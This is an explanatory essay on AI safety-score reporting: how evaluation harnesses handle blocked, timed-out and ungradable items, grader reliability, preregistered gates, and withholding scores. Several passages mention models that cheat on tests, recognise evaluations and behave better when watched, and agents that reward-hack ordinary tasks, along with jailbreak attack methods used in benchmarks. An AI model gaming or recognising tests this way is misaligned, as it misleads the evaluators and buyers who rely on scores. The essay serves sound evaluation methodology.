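# When an Evaluation Tool Should Withhold a Safety Score

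## What a safety score claims and how it can be wrong

A safety score is a number that summarises how an AI model behaved on a set of safety tests, for example the share of harmful requests it fulfilled. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, independent testers use them to rank models, and companies use them to decide which model to buy. Software called an evaluation harness sends the tests to the model, collects the answers, passes them on for grading and calculates the score. The harness usually reports a score however badly the run went, because the calculation only requires dividing one count by another, which is still possible when a tenth of the tests never produced a result.

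When something goes wrong in a run, a tool can withhold the score, which means publishing no number and stating the reason, or flag it, which means publishing the number with a warning. The right choice depends on what went wrong and on what readers will take the number to mean.

### From request to percentage

One test case is an item, and in a safety test an item is most often a single harmful request, such as a plea for help with breaking into a company's network. The harness sends the item to the model and stores the answer. A grader then labels the answer safe or unsafe. People can do this work, and so can a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, which is how Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* turns each reply into a 1 or a 0. More often the grader is a second language model with written instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration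 Choices?*, describes that as the typical arrangement, with the resulting rate as the headline figure. Last comes the average. If G answers received a label, and U of those labels were "unsafe", then

unsafe rate = U / G.

G counts only graded answers. The formula does not include the number of items the tester planned to run.

The percentage also doesn't show how the tester produced it. HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, exists in at least two forms, and results from both carry its name. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original test applies 16 attack methods, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals, to each request, and one classifier grades the replies. HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, sends the same kind of request without an attack method and uses a different classifier. A model will presumably look safer on HELM's version.

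Little of this reaches someone who sees the score in a headline or a product catalogue. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models fared worst. Microsoft offers its customers a leaderboard of the "safest models", and *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) presents safety as a criterion for choosing a model, alongside quality, cost and throughput. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports.

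Such a reader will probably take "5% unsafe" to mean that the model, in use, fulfils about one harmful request in twenty. Testers tend to claim less. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, cautions that a good grade indicates low risk relative to other available models, within the hazards tested, and does not mean that a system is free of risk. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits the claims that a result can support. That guidance is mainly about capability tests, but the same point applies to safety tests.

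### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to help users and decision-makers choose between models (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public ones: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether a model still refuses when the user tries common tricks to get round its refusals.

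The public evaluations differ considerably in how they work. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on threats to national security and public safety, each with its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. Scale AI, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one and has a panel of language models grade the answers. OR-Bench mostly tests for the opposite fault, over-refusal. One of its sets contains harmless prompts that sound sensitive, and the other contains toxic prompts that a model should refuse.

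Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same harm type, then combines the two rates in a mean that gives refusals more weight. The choice of weight can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. In a plain weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals (an illustrative figure, not the company's), B leads by 88.3 to 86.7. With four-fifths on refusals, A leads by 90 to 87. Neither ranking contains a mistake. The choice between them depends on how much harmless work a buyer should give up for one more refusal of a harmful request, which no check on the run can determine.

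A second design choice is whether to test a model alone or with the filters around it. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own endpoint, the interface that customers use, where the developer may run filters. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. This setup is meant to simulate what a motivated bad actor could do with each model, and it makes sense for that purpose because someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install a filter. But a gap between an open and a proprietary model on this index may come from the models, the filters or both. A company that plans to run an open model behind its own filter also learns little from the index about that combination.

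MLCommons lists systems with moderation separately from bare models. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* goes further and argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Results with safeguards show whether the safeguards work, and results without them show how much risk would remain if they failed.

The index also has a deliberately narrow scope. Its first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, as well as data privacy, where much depends on context. A high score is evidence about a short list of harms. (The similarly named Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is something else again, a set of grades that a review panel gives to companies.)

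The model reports in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* give a percentage and a definition for each benchmark instead of a composite score. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% for chemical misuse is the chance that one attack attempt breaks through its safeguards. Its 0.8% for reward hacking is the share of runs in which the model, working as an agent, cheated to complete an ordinary task. The two figures have almost nothing in common except that both are small percentages where lower is better.

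### Three things called abstention

Writers on AI testing use "abstain" and "refuse" for events at three different points in this process.

When a model refuses a request, the refusal is a valid result, because the test is meant to measure behaviour. It counts in the model's favour if the request was harmful and against it if the request was harmless. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 leading models identical prompts from biological research and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Because the benchmark is largely about legitimate research, a rate near the top of that range does not show that a model is safe.

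When a grader declines to label an item, the test has no result even though the model has answered. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used the language model Claude to grade a small Brazilian-Portuguese model and several rivals. Claude would not score two of the six safety items in one benchmark, whatever the tested model had written. The software averaged the other four, and the report did not mention the missing scores. Eight earlier results files had the same gap. By contrast, when a content filter blocks the grader in DataRobot's evaluation software, *safety_refusal*, the program marks the item inconclusive rather than giving it a zero, because the tested agent did nothing wrong.

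A tool withholds a score when it has labels from which it could compute a percentage but publishes none because the run failed some check. Unlabelled answers may be the reason for this decision. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating systems that operate in a feedback loop, recommends reporting abstention next to the results rather than burying it in the data preparation. Readers also need to know why a score is missing, because a failed check is not the only possible cause. MLCommons, for example, has left several systems out of its results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the omission.

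### A run that prints 5.0%

Suppose a tool sends 500 harmful requests to a model through its provider's interface. The provider's filter blocks 30 of them before the model answers, and 10 more time out. The model answers the other 460, but the grader returns no usable label for 20 of those answers. Of the 440 that remain, 22 are unsafe. The tool divides 22 by 440 and prints 5.0%.

| What happened to the item | Items |
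|---|---|
| Provider's filter blocked the request | 30 |
| Request timed out | 10 |
| Model answered, no usable label | 20 |
| Grader labelled the answer safe | 418 |
| Grader labelled the answer unsafe | 22 |
| **Scheduled** | **500** |

This is a fairly ordinary run. *Running Evals*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect harness, treats errors, crashes, time limits and retries as a normal part of the work. Coverage, the share of scheduled items with a usable result, is 88%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 5.0% can still mislead in several ways.

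The most visible problem is the 60 missing items. They may differ from the 440 that got through, since a filter is likely to catch the most blatant requests. The rate would be 4.4% if all 60 had ended safely and 16.4% if all 60 had ended in an unsafe answer. Leaving out missing items also creates a bad incentive. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which scores online shops on their readiness for AI shopping agents, points out that a score based only on the pages an agent could read rewards a merchant for hiding the rest.

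The score is also imprecise. The 440 graded requests are a sample of the much larger number that the tester could have written, and a different sample would have given a different count. A standard 95% interval for 22 in 440 runs from about 3.3% to 7.5%. Smaller tests are much less precise. Menezes and colleagues replaced a 16-item safety test with a 218-item one because the smaller test could not reliably distinguish even 93.8% from 75%, a difference of three items.

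The grader may be wrong. Zhang found that rewording the grader's instructions changed the measured harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, from 13.3% to 37.5%, even though the model's answers and the grading model stayed the same.

Finally, a safety score can be wrong because the tested model cheated, or because it recognised the test and behaved better than it would in use. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) gives the second possibility as one reason aggregate safety scores are hard to trust.

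More testing fixes only one of these faults. Doubling the run to 1,000 requests narrows the interval, but the score stays just as wrong if the grader is lenient or the model recognises the test. Retrying the missing items may recover the ten that timed out, but the filter will probably block the same 30 requests again.

### The case for publishing a rough number

MLCommons warns that its benchmark has substantial uncertainty from prompt sampling, grader errors and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. It publishes its grades anyway, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Buyers who find no score will still buy a model. They will rely on price, reputation or the developer's assurances, which are unlikely to be better guides to safety than a flawed test. NIST suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources,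 and those organisations are also the least able to run a replacement test.

Zhang's figures give the argument some support. Although the rates varied widely, DeepSeek V3 had the highest of six models under all twelve wordings of the instructions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, tying with GPT-4.1 under one wording. A buyer who only wanted to avoid the worst of the six could have relied on any of the twelve, but one choosing between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 could not, because their order depended on the wording. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed test can supply comparative evidence if it is repeatable, stress-tested and reported with its uncertainty, but that its numbers do not certify that a model is safe.

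Whether to withhold a score therefore depends largely on the decision it will inform. If the 60 missing results were the only fault in the 500-item run, a buyer who rejects any model above 20% could still use the result, because the worst case is 16.4%. Withholding it would deprive that buyer of useful information. A buyer with a 10% limit could not decide from this run, but reporting only 5.0% would make the model appear to pass. Publishing the range from 4.4% to 16.4% would serve both buyers better than publishing only 5.0% or withholding the result.

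The argument is much weaker when the size of the error is unknown. If the model recognised the test, the 440 labels don't show how far its ordinary behaviour is from 5.0%, so the tester has no range to publish. Comparing models instead doesn't help either, because a model that recognises the test can rank above one that doesn't for that reason alone.

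## Fixing the preconditions and the possible results before the run

Each fault in the 500-request run left the tester with a choice, such as whether to count the blocked requests or whether to trust the grader. A tester who makes those choices after seeing the 5.0% score already knows which options would improve it. It is safer to decide before the run what claim the score is meant to support, what must be true of the run for that claim to hold, and which kinds of result the tool may report.

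### Writing the claim

"Model M is safe" is too vague to check, because no fault in a run would clearly contradict it. A usable claim for the example might read:

> According to grader G, model M gave an unsafe answer to X% of harmful requests like those in set R when used through its provider's public interface, with the provider's filter on, in the week of the test.

Each part of this claim depends on a condition that could fail. The harness must have called model M and not an older version, and the requests that reached grading must still resemble set R. The claim's wording also affects how the tester treats the 30 requests that the filter blocked. Because the claim is about the service, a block counts as the service's behavior. If the claim were about the model alone, a block would mean that nobody saw how the model would have answered.

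Removing a qualifier from a claim usually makes the claim harder to support. If a claim includes "according to grader G", the tester only has to show that G worked as configured. Without those words, the claim is about unsafe answers themselves, so the tester also needs evidence that people would agree with G's labels.

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Peiying Zhu and Sidi Chang call this kind of agreement a claim contract and give it five entries. They wrote it for finding faults in a system whose own behaviour determines what testers can observe, but it also applies fairly well to safety scores.

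| Entry in the contract | In the 500-request run |
|---|---|
| The evidence that must exist before a score is defined | Usable labels for enough of the 500 requests, from a grader that the tester has checked |
| The sampling unit behind the margin of error | The request: asking each one ten times gives 5,000 answers but still only 500 requests |
| The variable that measures exposure to the thing tested | Whether the model received the harmful request, not whether the harness sent it |
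| The normal condition against which an alarm is judged | The usual rate of blocks and refusals on the same service with the same requests |
| The conclusions that are independent of each other | Whether the run finished, whether the grader is reliable, and how the model behaved |

The sampling unit can greatly change the margin of error. Zhu and Chang simulated 3,456,000 episodes but based their main error estimates on 20 components of the system, because episodes from the same component are not independent.

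Their study also shows why an alarm needs a stated reference. A detector meant to flag changed conditions took its reference data from one level of demand. Among 45 samples without any planted fault, it raised no alarm in the 15 from that level and raised an alarm in 29 from two other levels, where conditions really had changed. A reader who didn't know the reference could mistake those 29 alarms for a false-alarm rate of 64%.

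### Why the gates come before the result

A gate checks one precondition against a threshold. If the tester chooses the gate after the run, they can use it to remove an unwelcome score as easily as an invalid one.

Suppose the tester sees 22 unsafe answers out of 440, then rereads the requests and finds 40 that seem ambiguous, including 12 that got unsafe answers. Dropping the 40 leaves 10 unsafe answers out of 400, and the score falls from 5.0% to 2.5%. Dropping ambiguous requests may be sensible, since they are poor test items, but the tester might never have reread the requests if the score had been 1%.

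The same thing can happen with whole runs. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the tester makes five runs, each with 440 new requests, then finds some reason to discard all but the most favourable. The published score will be about 3.8% on average, even though every run was done properly and every calculation was correct. To guard against this, *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, requires the auditor to set a total error budget in advance. Every audit that starts uses up part of that budget, even if it never finishes.

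*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap reruns are a reason to register AI tests in advance, though some researchers have concluded the opposite. The expense of experiments used to discourage people from trying one analysis after another, and registration now has to supply that restraint. This seems right for safety scores, because a developer can often rerun a test overnight. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating content, warns that after a bad result a team may alter the system, the dataset, the criteria or the exclusion rules until a better result appears. Its study therefore treated every case examined earlier as diagnostic only. Once the team had seen the formal dataset, it could not tune a later version on that dataset and present the outcome as fresh evidence.

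*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a checklist for the team to complete before a run. The team records the thresholds and decision rules, the deviations the plan allows, the result it expects, and the checks it made on the items, scoring code and metrics. The expected result is easy to overlook, but a tester who has written down "between 3% and 10%" has a reason to investigate a score of 0%, whether or not anyone likes that score.

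The freeze can't be absolute, because some faults only show up in the results and have to be corrected before publication. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) registered its main hypotheses, scoring rubrics and statistical models before collecting data. Reading the raw answers next to their scores later revealed that a faulty text-matching rule had created a gap of 48 percentage points in one set of scores, and that a missing formatting step had produced an apparent 0% in another.

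In such a case, readers need a record of the change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a log of departures from its plan, including a switch to a different main estimator. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation choices alter rankings, logged 147 amendments and kept every negative result. It also reports four defective launches that the team halted and redid. A plan amended that often constrains the researchers only if readers can tell which amendments came after the results. For a safety tool, a reasonable policy is to apply any repair to every model and every item, recalculate all the scores, and publish the old and new figures together.

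Even with a log, registration doesn't fix a bad gate or stop a dishonest tester from running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* concedes that people can lie, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier and easier to detect. The independent check in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* compares digital fingerprints of the frozen files, which would reveal an unlogged edit to a threshold.

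### Two support gates and 72 units

Zhu and Chang tested their contract on a simulated decision-making policy with 24 components, run at three levels of demand. Each component at each demand level was one unit, for a total of 72. They planted faults in the components and checked whether an evaluator with access only to summary records could find them.

But the policy generates those records itself. If it hardly ever uses a component, the records will contain almost no sign of a fault in it, and a careless evaluator would report that the component is healthy. Similarly, if the model in a safety test never receives the harmful request, the absence of an unsafe answer is no evidence of good behaviour.

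Two gates screen out units with too little data. A clean reference run provides 15 blocks of records for each unit. A block supports the unit if its support count, a measure of how much relevant data it holds, is at least 12. The unit passes the first gate if at least 14 of the 15 blocks support it.

The second gate applies to the comparison between the reference run and the current run. Both runs must reach a count of 12 in the same blocks, again in at least 14 of the 15. Checking each run separately would not be enough. If the reference run falls short only in block 3 and the current run only in block 9, each has 14 good blocks, but only 13 blocks can be compared, so the unit fails.

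The gates lead to a fixed sequence of result states:

1. A unit that fails the first gate ends as "reference abstain".
2. A unit that passes the first gate but fails the second ends as "runtime abstain".
3. A unit that passes both is eligible for a result and ends as "detected" or "not detected".

"Not detected" therefore has a precise meaning: the evaluator had enough data to compare the two runs and found no stable difference.

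Of the 72 units, 55 passed the first gate and 54 of those passed the second, so the evaluator could give a supported answer for 75% of the units. Without the gates, it would also have given answers for the other 18, without marking them as guesses in the output.

Zhu and Chang also measured how often the evaluator reported a fault where they had planted none, which they call a false admission. It happened in none of the 20 components that still had usable units. That doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the chance of a false admission is p, then the chance of seeing none in 20 components is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

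p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

The upper bound is therefore 13.9% at 95% confidence, which is within the 20% tolerance Zhu and Chang had fixed beforehand. A 5% tolerance would have needed much more data, since by the same formula it takes 59 components with no false admissions to reach that bound.

They then report the findings under separate labels, with no overall pass or fail. One label shows whether the protocol ran as registered. Another shows whether the false-admission bound met the tolerance. This second label reads "safety confirmed", but "safety" here means the evaluator's low rate of false alarms, not the absence of harmful behaviour by an AI model. They report coverage as counts without a pass mark, and give each scientific hypothesis its own "pass", "fail" or "not estimable". Separate labels prevent a good result on one measure from offsetting a bad result on another. If a safety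 tool showed only an overall pass, excellent coverage could hide a poor grader.

Zhu and Chang ran all of this in one simulator, and they warn against copying their thresholds. There is no reason to think a count of 12, or 14 blocks out of 15, would suit a set of harmful requests. The study shows that software can carry out such a contract from start to finish, but it does not test whether anyone makes better decisions as a result. Zhu and Chang also point out that refusals may pile up on rarely used components, so the failures that affect small groups of users may never be evaluated.

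### Claiming only a comparison

A tester can also limit the claim to which of two models did better. *When No Benchmark Exists* builds its contract around claims of this kind. Its example is a Norwegian public agency that has to choose a model without a suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. In a tool called SimpleAudit, one language model (the auditor) questions the tested model over several turns, and another (the grader) rates the severity of any failure. The tool converts the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

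Gautam and colleagues, who built SimpleAudit, had no correct labels to compare its scores with, so they set three other requirements. The score had to separate ordinary models from copies whose refusals someone had deliberately disabled. The tested model had to explain more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the grader did. And the average score had to stabilize as they repeated the test. SimpleAudit met all three. On the third requirement, the score from a single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points away from its ten-run average, while an average of nine runs was within 0.9 points.

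A rating can meet one of these requirements and fail another, which is a good reason to have more than one. Gautam and colleagues also applied them to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that rates transcripts on 38 dimensions. On "unprompted bizarre behaviour", the variation came mostly from the tested model, as required, but for two of the three model sizes the rating did not distinguish the ordinary models from the disabled copies. A tester who checked only the source of the variation would have accepted it as a safety measure. Having 38 dimensions also makes it easy to select one after seeing the results, so a tester who wants a score from Petri has to choose the dimension and the method of averaging before the run.

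The contract attached to SimpleAudit permits statements such as "this model scored higher than that one" only if both models were tested with the same scenarios, rubric, auditor, grader, sampling settings and number of reruns. It excludes claims of general safety, complete coverage of hazards, legal compliance and fitness for deployment. The Norwegian results show why these exclusions matter. At the largest size, Borealis did better than Gemma 3, scoring 43.7 against 37.6, but still failed at the most severe level in 15.3% of scenarios. At the smallest size, the gap was 0.8 points, which was within the variation between reruns and therefore too small to rank the two models.

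A buyer with a fixed limit needs a claim like the one for the 500-request run, not a comparison like this.

### Five result states

When something breaks in a run, a programmer may store a zero, but in a safety test an unsafe rate of zero is a perfect score. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) addresses the same problem in a system that combines five detectors of AI-generated images, where a zero would mean complete confidence that an image is real. The paper's rules therefore require a failed detector to return "None", treat infinite and undefined values as failures, and forbid any verdict when all five detectors fail.

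A safety tool needs at least five states.

| State | What the tool publishes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | The number and its margin of error | The run passed every gate |
| Flagged | The number, with a warning that names the failed gate | The fault is real, but too small to change what readers can conclude |
| Bounded | The lowest and highest possible values | Results are missing, and the tool can calculate the most they could change |
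| Withheld | No number, and the reason | The run failed a gate, and the tool cannot limit the effect |
| Not run | No number, and the reason | The tester never started the run |

The tool has no separate state for a bad result. If a run passes every gate, its result is "scored", even when the model gives unsafe answers to 60% of requests.

A run that starts but breaks down partway should count as "withheld". Otherwise, a tester could abandon any run that was going badly and list it as "not run". "Not run" is for evaluations that never start, for example because the provider prohibits benchmarking.

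The "flagged" result needs a lower limit, below which the tool withholds the score. The image system had no such limit and refused to give a verdict only if all five detectors failed. If four failed, it could still return a confident answer with a warning, and *Fusion Under Component Failure* reports that this answer can be the opposite of the correct one. Few readers will realize from a warning that they should ignore the number next to it.

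The tool also needs a rule for runs that fail several gates at once. Usually it should apply the most restrictive state. For example, missing results might call for bounds, but calculating those bounds assumes that the existing labels are right. If the grader has also failed its check, the bounds are unreliable, and the tool should withhold the score.

### Auditors and tornadoes

Financial auditors have long worked with a fixed set of outcomes. They give an unmodified opinion when they have enough evidence and find the accounts free of material error, meaning error large enough to matter to readers. For all other cases, *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the international auditing standards board (IAASB), provides three modified opinions. The Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps the same three.

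The choice among them depends on whether the auditor has found an error or lacks the evidence to look for one, and on whether the effect is pervasive. An effect is pervasive if, for instance, it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts or affects a substantial part of the accounts. When the effect is material but limited, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the stated matter. When the auditor has evidence of pervasive error, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. When the evidence is missing and any errors could be pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion, and must state why the evidence was missing.

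An auditor's qualified opinion is close to a flagged or bounded score, and a disclaimer is close to a withheld one. An adverse opinion fits less well, because an auditor judges accounts that someone else prepared, while a harness produces its own number. The comparison is useful because auditors distinguish accounts that are wrong from accounts they could not assess. A tool loses that distinction if it shows the same red mark for an unsafe model and a broken run.

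In extremely rare cases, the IAASB standard requires a disclaimer even though the auditor has enough evidence on each uncertainty, because the uncertainties may interact. That supports limiting how many flags one score can carry. The standard also forbids an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the whole accounts from approving a single part of them in the same report. Safety tools probably shouldn't always copy this rule. A grader failure makes every category's score unsound, but if the overall score fails because one category of requests lost its data, the scores for the other categories may still be sound.

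The second precedent comes from meteorology. Nobody can measure the wind along a tornado's whole path, so the US National Weather Service infers its strength from the worst damage it caused and rates it from EF0 to EF5 on the Enhanced Fujita scale. A tornado that crosses empty grassland may leave nothing to rate. Under the service's instructions (National Weather Service, 2021), the forecaster can record it as "EF-Unknown" but must briefly explain why it has no rating. Examples in the instructions include a tornado that stayed over a lake, one in mountains that surveyors could hardly reach, and one that crossed an area an earlier tornado had already destroyed.

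Before this category came into use, such tornadoes usually received the weakest rating, F0 or EF0. *Changes in Tornado Climatology Accompanying the Enhanced Fujita Scale* (Edwards, Brooks and Cohn, 2021) describes that rating as the default for tornadoes that did no damage or whose damage nobody could inspect. Anyone who used the records could have mistaken missing evidence for evidence of weak wind. A harness that stores a zero for a failed run makes the same error by recording missing evidence as a result.

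*Errors, Oddities and Artifacts in U.S. Tornado Data, 1995–2021* (Edwards, Elliott and colleagues) reports that 1,864 tornadoes from 1953 to 1982 were rated "unknown" until 2016, when the Storm Prediction Center estimated a rating for each from its path length and recorded losses. It rated 1,038 of them F0 and the other 826 F1 or higher, including six at F4. Some of these tornadoes had caused losses, so they are not a fair sample of tornadoes that hit nothing. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, treating every unknown as F0 would have been wrong for almost half of them.

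The new EF-Unknown category was valid before 2013, but forecasters did not use it until 2016, because their software was limited and there was no explicit policy. From then until 2021 it covered 606 tornadoes, or 8.1% of the total. A category goes unused if the software can't store it or no rule tells people to use it. Analysts also have to keep it separate from the other ratings. Edwards, Brooks and Cohn left the EF-Unknown tornadoes out of their analysis rather than counting them as zeros, since some may have done damage that nobody saw.

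### Gates for the 500-request run

The order of the gates matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, measuring a grader's accuracy makes no sense if the answers came from the wrong model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies its gates in a fixed order to decide which test items are eligible for scoring, and logs the items it screens out. Some of its gates depend on the tested model, such as whether the model could answer the original question. That suits a study of consistency, but in a safety ranking it could mean scoring two models on different sets of requests.

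For the example run, the tester could register the following gates. Each still needs a threshold, and how strict it should be depends on the decision the score will inform.

| Precondition | Gate | Result if the run fails |
|---|---|---|
| The harness tested what the claim describes | The log shows the registered model version, interface, filter setting, request set and grader | Withheld |
| The scoring code works | The code gives correct results on answers with known labels, and a reader finds no mismatch in a sample of real answers and their labels | Not run until repaired; withheld if the fault appears later and recalculation cannot fix it |
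| The tester has reported every attempt | Each run that started appears in the log with its outcome | Withheld |
| Enough requests produced a usable result | The missing results could not move the score across the buyer's limit | Bounded |
| The score is precise enough | The margin of error is narrow enough for the decision | Flagged or withheld, depending on the width |
| The score is within the range that the test can measure | The requests can still distinguish safer from less safe models at this level | Flagged, or withheld if the number would mislead |
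| The grader is reliable | Its labels agree with those of careful human graders, on unsafe answers as well as safe ones | Withheld, unless the tester can measure the error and correct for it |
| The model behaved as it would in use | The tester looked for cheating and for signs that the model recognised the test, and found too little to affect the score | Withheld |

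## Handling items that failed, were blocked or could not be graded

In the 500-request run, 60 requests have no label. The provider's filter blocked 30 of them, 10 timed out, and the grader gave no usable label for 20 answers. A tool can leave these requests out, count them as safe or count them as unsafe, and each choice gives a different unsafe rate.

| Treatment of the 60 requests | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
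|---|---|---|
| Count all 60 as safe | 22 / 500 | 4.4% |
| Count the blocks as safe and leave out the other 30 | 22 / 470 | 4.7% |
| Leave out all 60 | 22 / 440 | 5.0% |
| Count the blocks as safe and the other 30 as unsafe | 52 / 500 | 10.4% |
| Count all 60 as unsafe | 82 / 500 | 16.4% |

The highest rate is nearly four times the lowest, although all five use the same 440 labels. A tester who doesn't change the settings gets the harness's default treatment. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, counts provider blocks and API errors as refusals, so a dropped connection improves a model's result. This also hides the missing responses, because the study reports 38,947 judgements, the full total for 493 attacks on 79 models.

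### How Inspect records a failure

Inspect, the harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs a piece of code called a scorer on each answer. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the scorer can record three outcomes:

- A score is a verdict on the tested model, and it counts in the average.
- A raised error means that the scoring broke down, for example because the grader's API failed. Inspect logs the error, and the item gets no score.
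- An "unscored" result means that the scorer ran but could not reach a verdict, typically because the grader's reply contained no readable grade. Inspect keeps the reason and leaves the item out of the average.

Inspect counts an answer as incorrect if it is unreadable because the tested model didn't follow the required format. If the grader's reply is unreadable for the same reason, Inspect leaves the item unscored, because the tested model didn't cause the problem.

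UK AISI gives an example with four items: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two items. A complete test with two correct answers out of four would give the same figure. Next to the score, Inspect lists two scored items and one unscored item, and it records the error elsewhere. Coverage calculated from those two counts would be 2 out of 3 instead of 2 out of 4, so a tool should divide the number of scored items by the number of items in the registered set.

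Repeating each item can hide more unscored attempts. If a tester asks every question twice and one attempt is unscored, Inspect's default method averages only the scored attempts and counts the item as scored. A grader could fail on half of all answers, and the summary might still show no unscored items. The log still contains each attempt, so a tool can count the failures there.

Some defaults that are strict in a capability test can be lenient in a safety test. Inspect by default gives an empty answer a zero, which means "wrong" in a maths test but "safe" in a safety test where 1 stands for "unsafe". UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* explains that an item that reaches its time limit also gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". If the task was to break into a computer, a model that ran out of time halfway through would appear to have done no harm.

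### Error settings and filter blocks

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes three Inspect settings that control what happens after an error. The first, fail_on_error, sets how many errors a run may contain. By default, Inspect stops at the first error. A value of 0.1 allows errors in up to 10% of the items, a value of 5 allows five errors, and "False" allows any number. The strict default wastes less work than it seems to, because Inspect keeps the finished items and can later rerun only the failed ones. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for a collection of ready-made tests, also advises developers to let errors crash the run unless they have a clear reason not to.

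The second setting, score_on_error, scores whatever the model had done by the time the error occurred. If the third item in the four-item example had failed while the model was still working, and the scorer had judged the partial work incorrect, accuracy would be 1 out of 3. The setting makes sense for agents, since a crash can be a real failure of the agent. But if a tester also allows unlimited errors, Inspect always marks the run a "success", so a tool can't rely on that status to tell whether the run was sound.

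The third, retry_on_error, reruns a failed item a set number of times, which raises coverage but can also bias the score.

An error tolerance can't replace a coverage gate, because it counts only some of the requests that produce no usable result. Suppose the tester runs the 500 requests with fail_on_error at 0.1, and the ten timeouts reach Inspect as API errors, for an error rate of 2%. The 20 answers without a label are unscored and don't count as errors. The 30 blocks don't count either if the provider reports them as refusals, because Inspect treats a filter's refusal as ordinary output. The run stays within its 10% tolerance even though 12% of the requests produced no usable result.

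The result depends on how the provider reports blocked requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier on one of its newer Claude models declines a request, the user receives a normal response with a refusal marker. Inspect would pass that response on for scoring, and the grader would presumably mark it safe, giving a result of 4.7%. If another provider blocked the same requests but returned errors, the result would be 5.0%.

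Graders can also refuse or be blocked. The content filter that can block DataRobot's grader returns HTTP code 400, which any program will recognise as a failure. But when Claude declined to grade two safety items for Menezes and colleagues, the reply arrived with code 200, which means success. A tool therefore has to look for refusal markers even in replies with a success code.

Inspect's fail_on_refusal option turns such refusals into errors. It would probably end a test made of harmful requests within minutes if used alone, because the first error stops the run. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* recommends combining it with a tolerance for errors if testers want the run to continue. The option also applies to graders unless the tester exempts them.

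### Tools that refuse to pass a thin test

Items can also be missing because the tester never sent them. LM Evaluation Harness, another widely used tool, has a --limit option that runs only a fixed number of examples per task, so that a developer can check a setup without a full run. LM Evaluation Harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* tells users never to report such results as benchmark scores. A tool could enforce this rule, but only if it measures coverage against the full registered set. Otherwise, a run limited to 50 requests, all of them graded, would appear to have 100% coverage.

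An evaluation module for Drupal, the website software, has a coverage gate that fails a run if fewer than half of the questions could be scored, however high the other scores are, according to Drupal's *Scoring and quality gates*. The module counts real scores of zero in the average but leaves out questions whose graders broke down. Drupal's *Troubleshooting* explains that the gate is there to prevent a temporary grader outage from leading to a pass on "a lucky subset". It also says that the module used to record non-numeric replies from the grader as zero, the worst possible score, and that some averages changed when it began treating them as errors.

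Requiring scores for only half of the questions is a lenient standard. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the graders score 50 of them, and 45 of those pass. The pass rate is 90%, well above the module's default requirement of 80%. If the 50 unscored questions had all failed, the true rate would be 45%.

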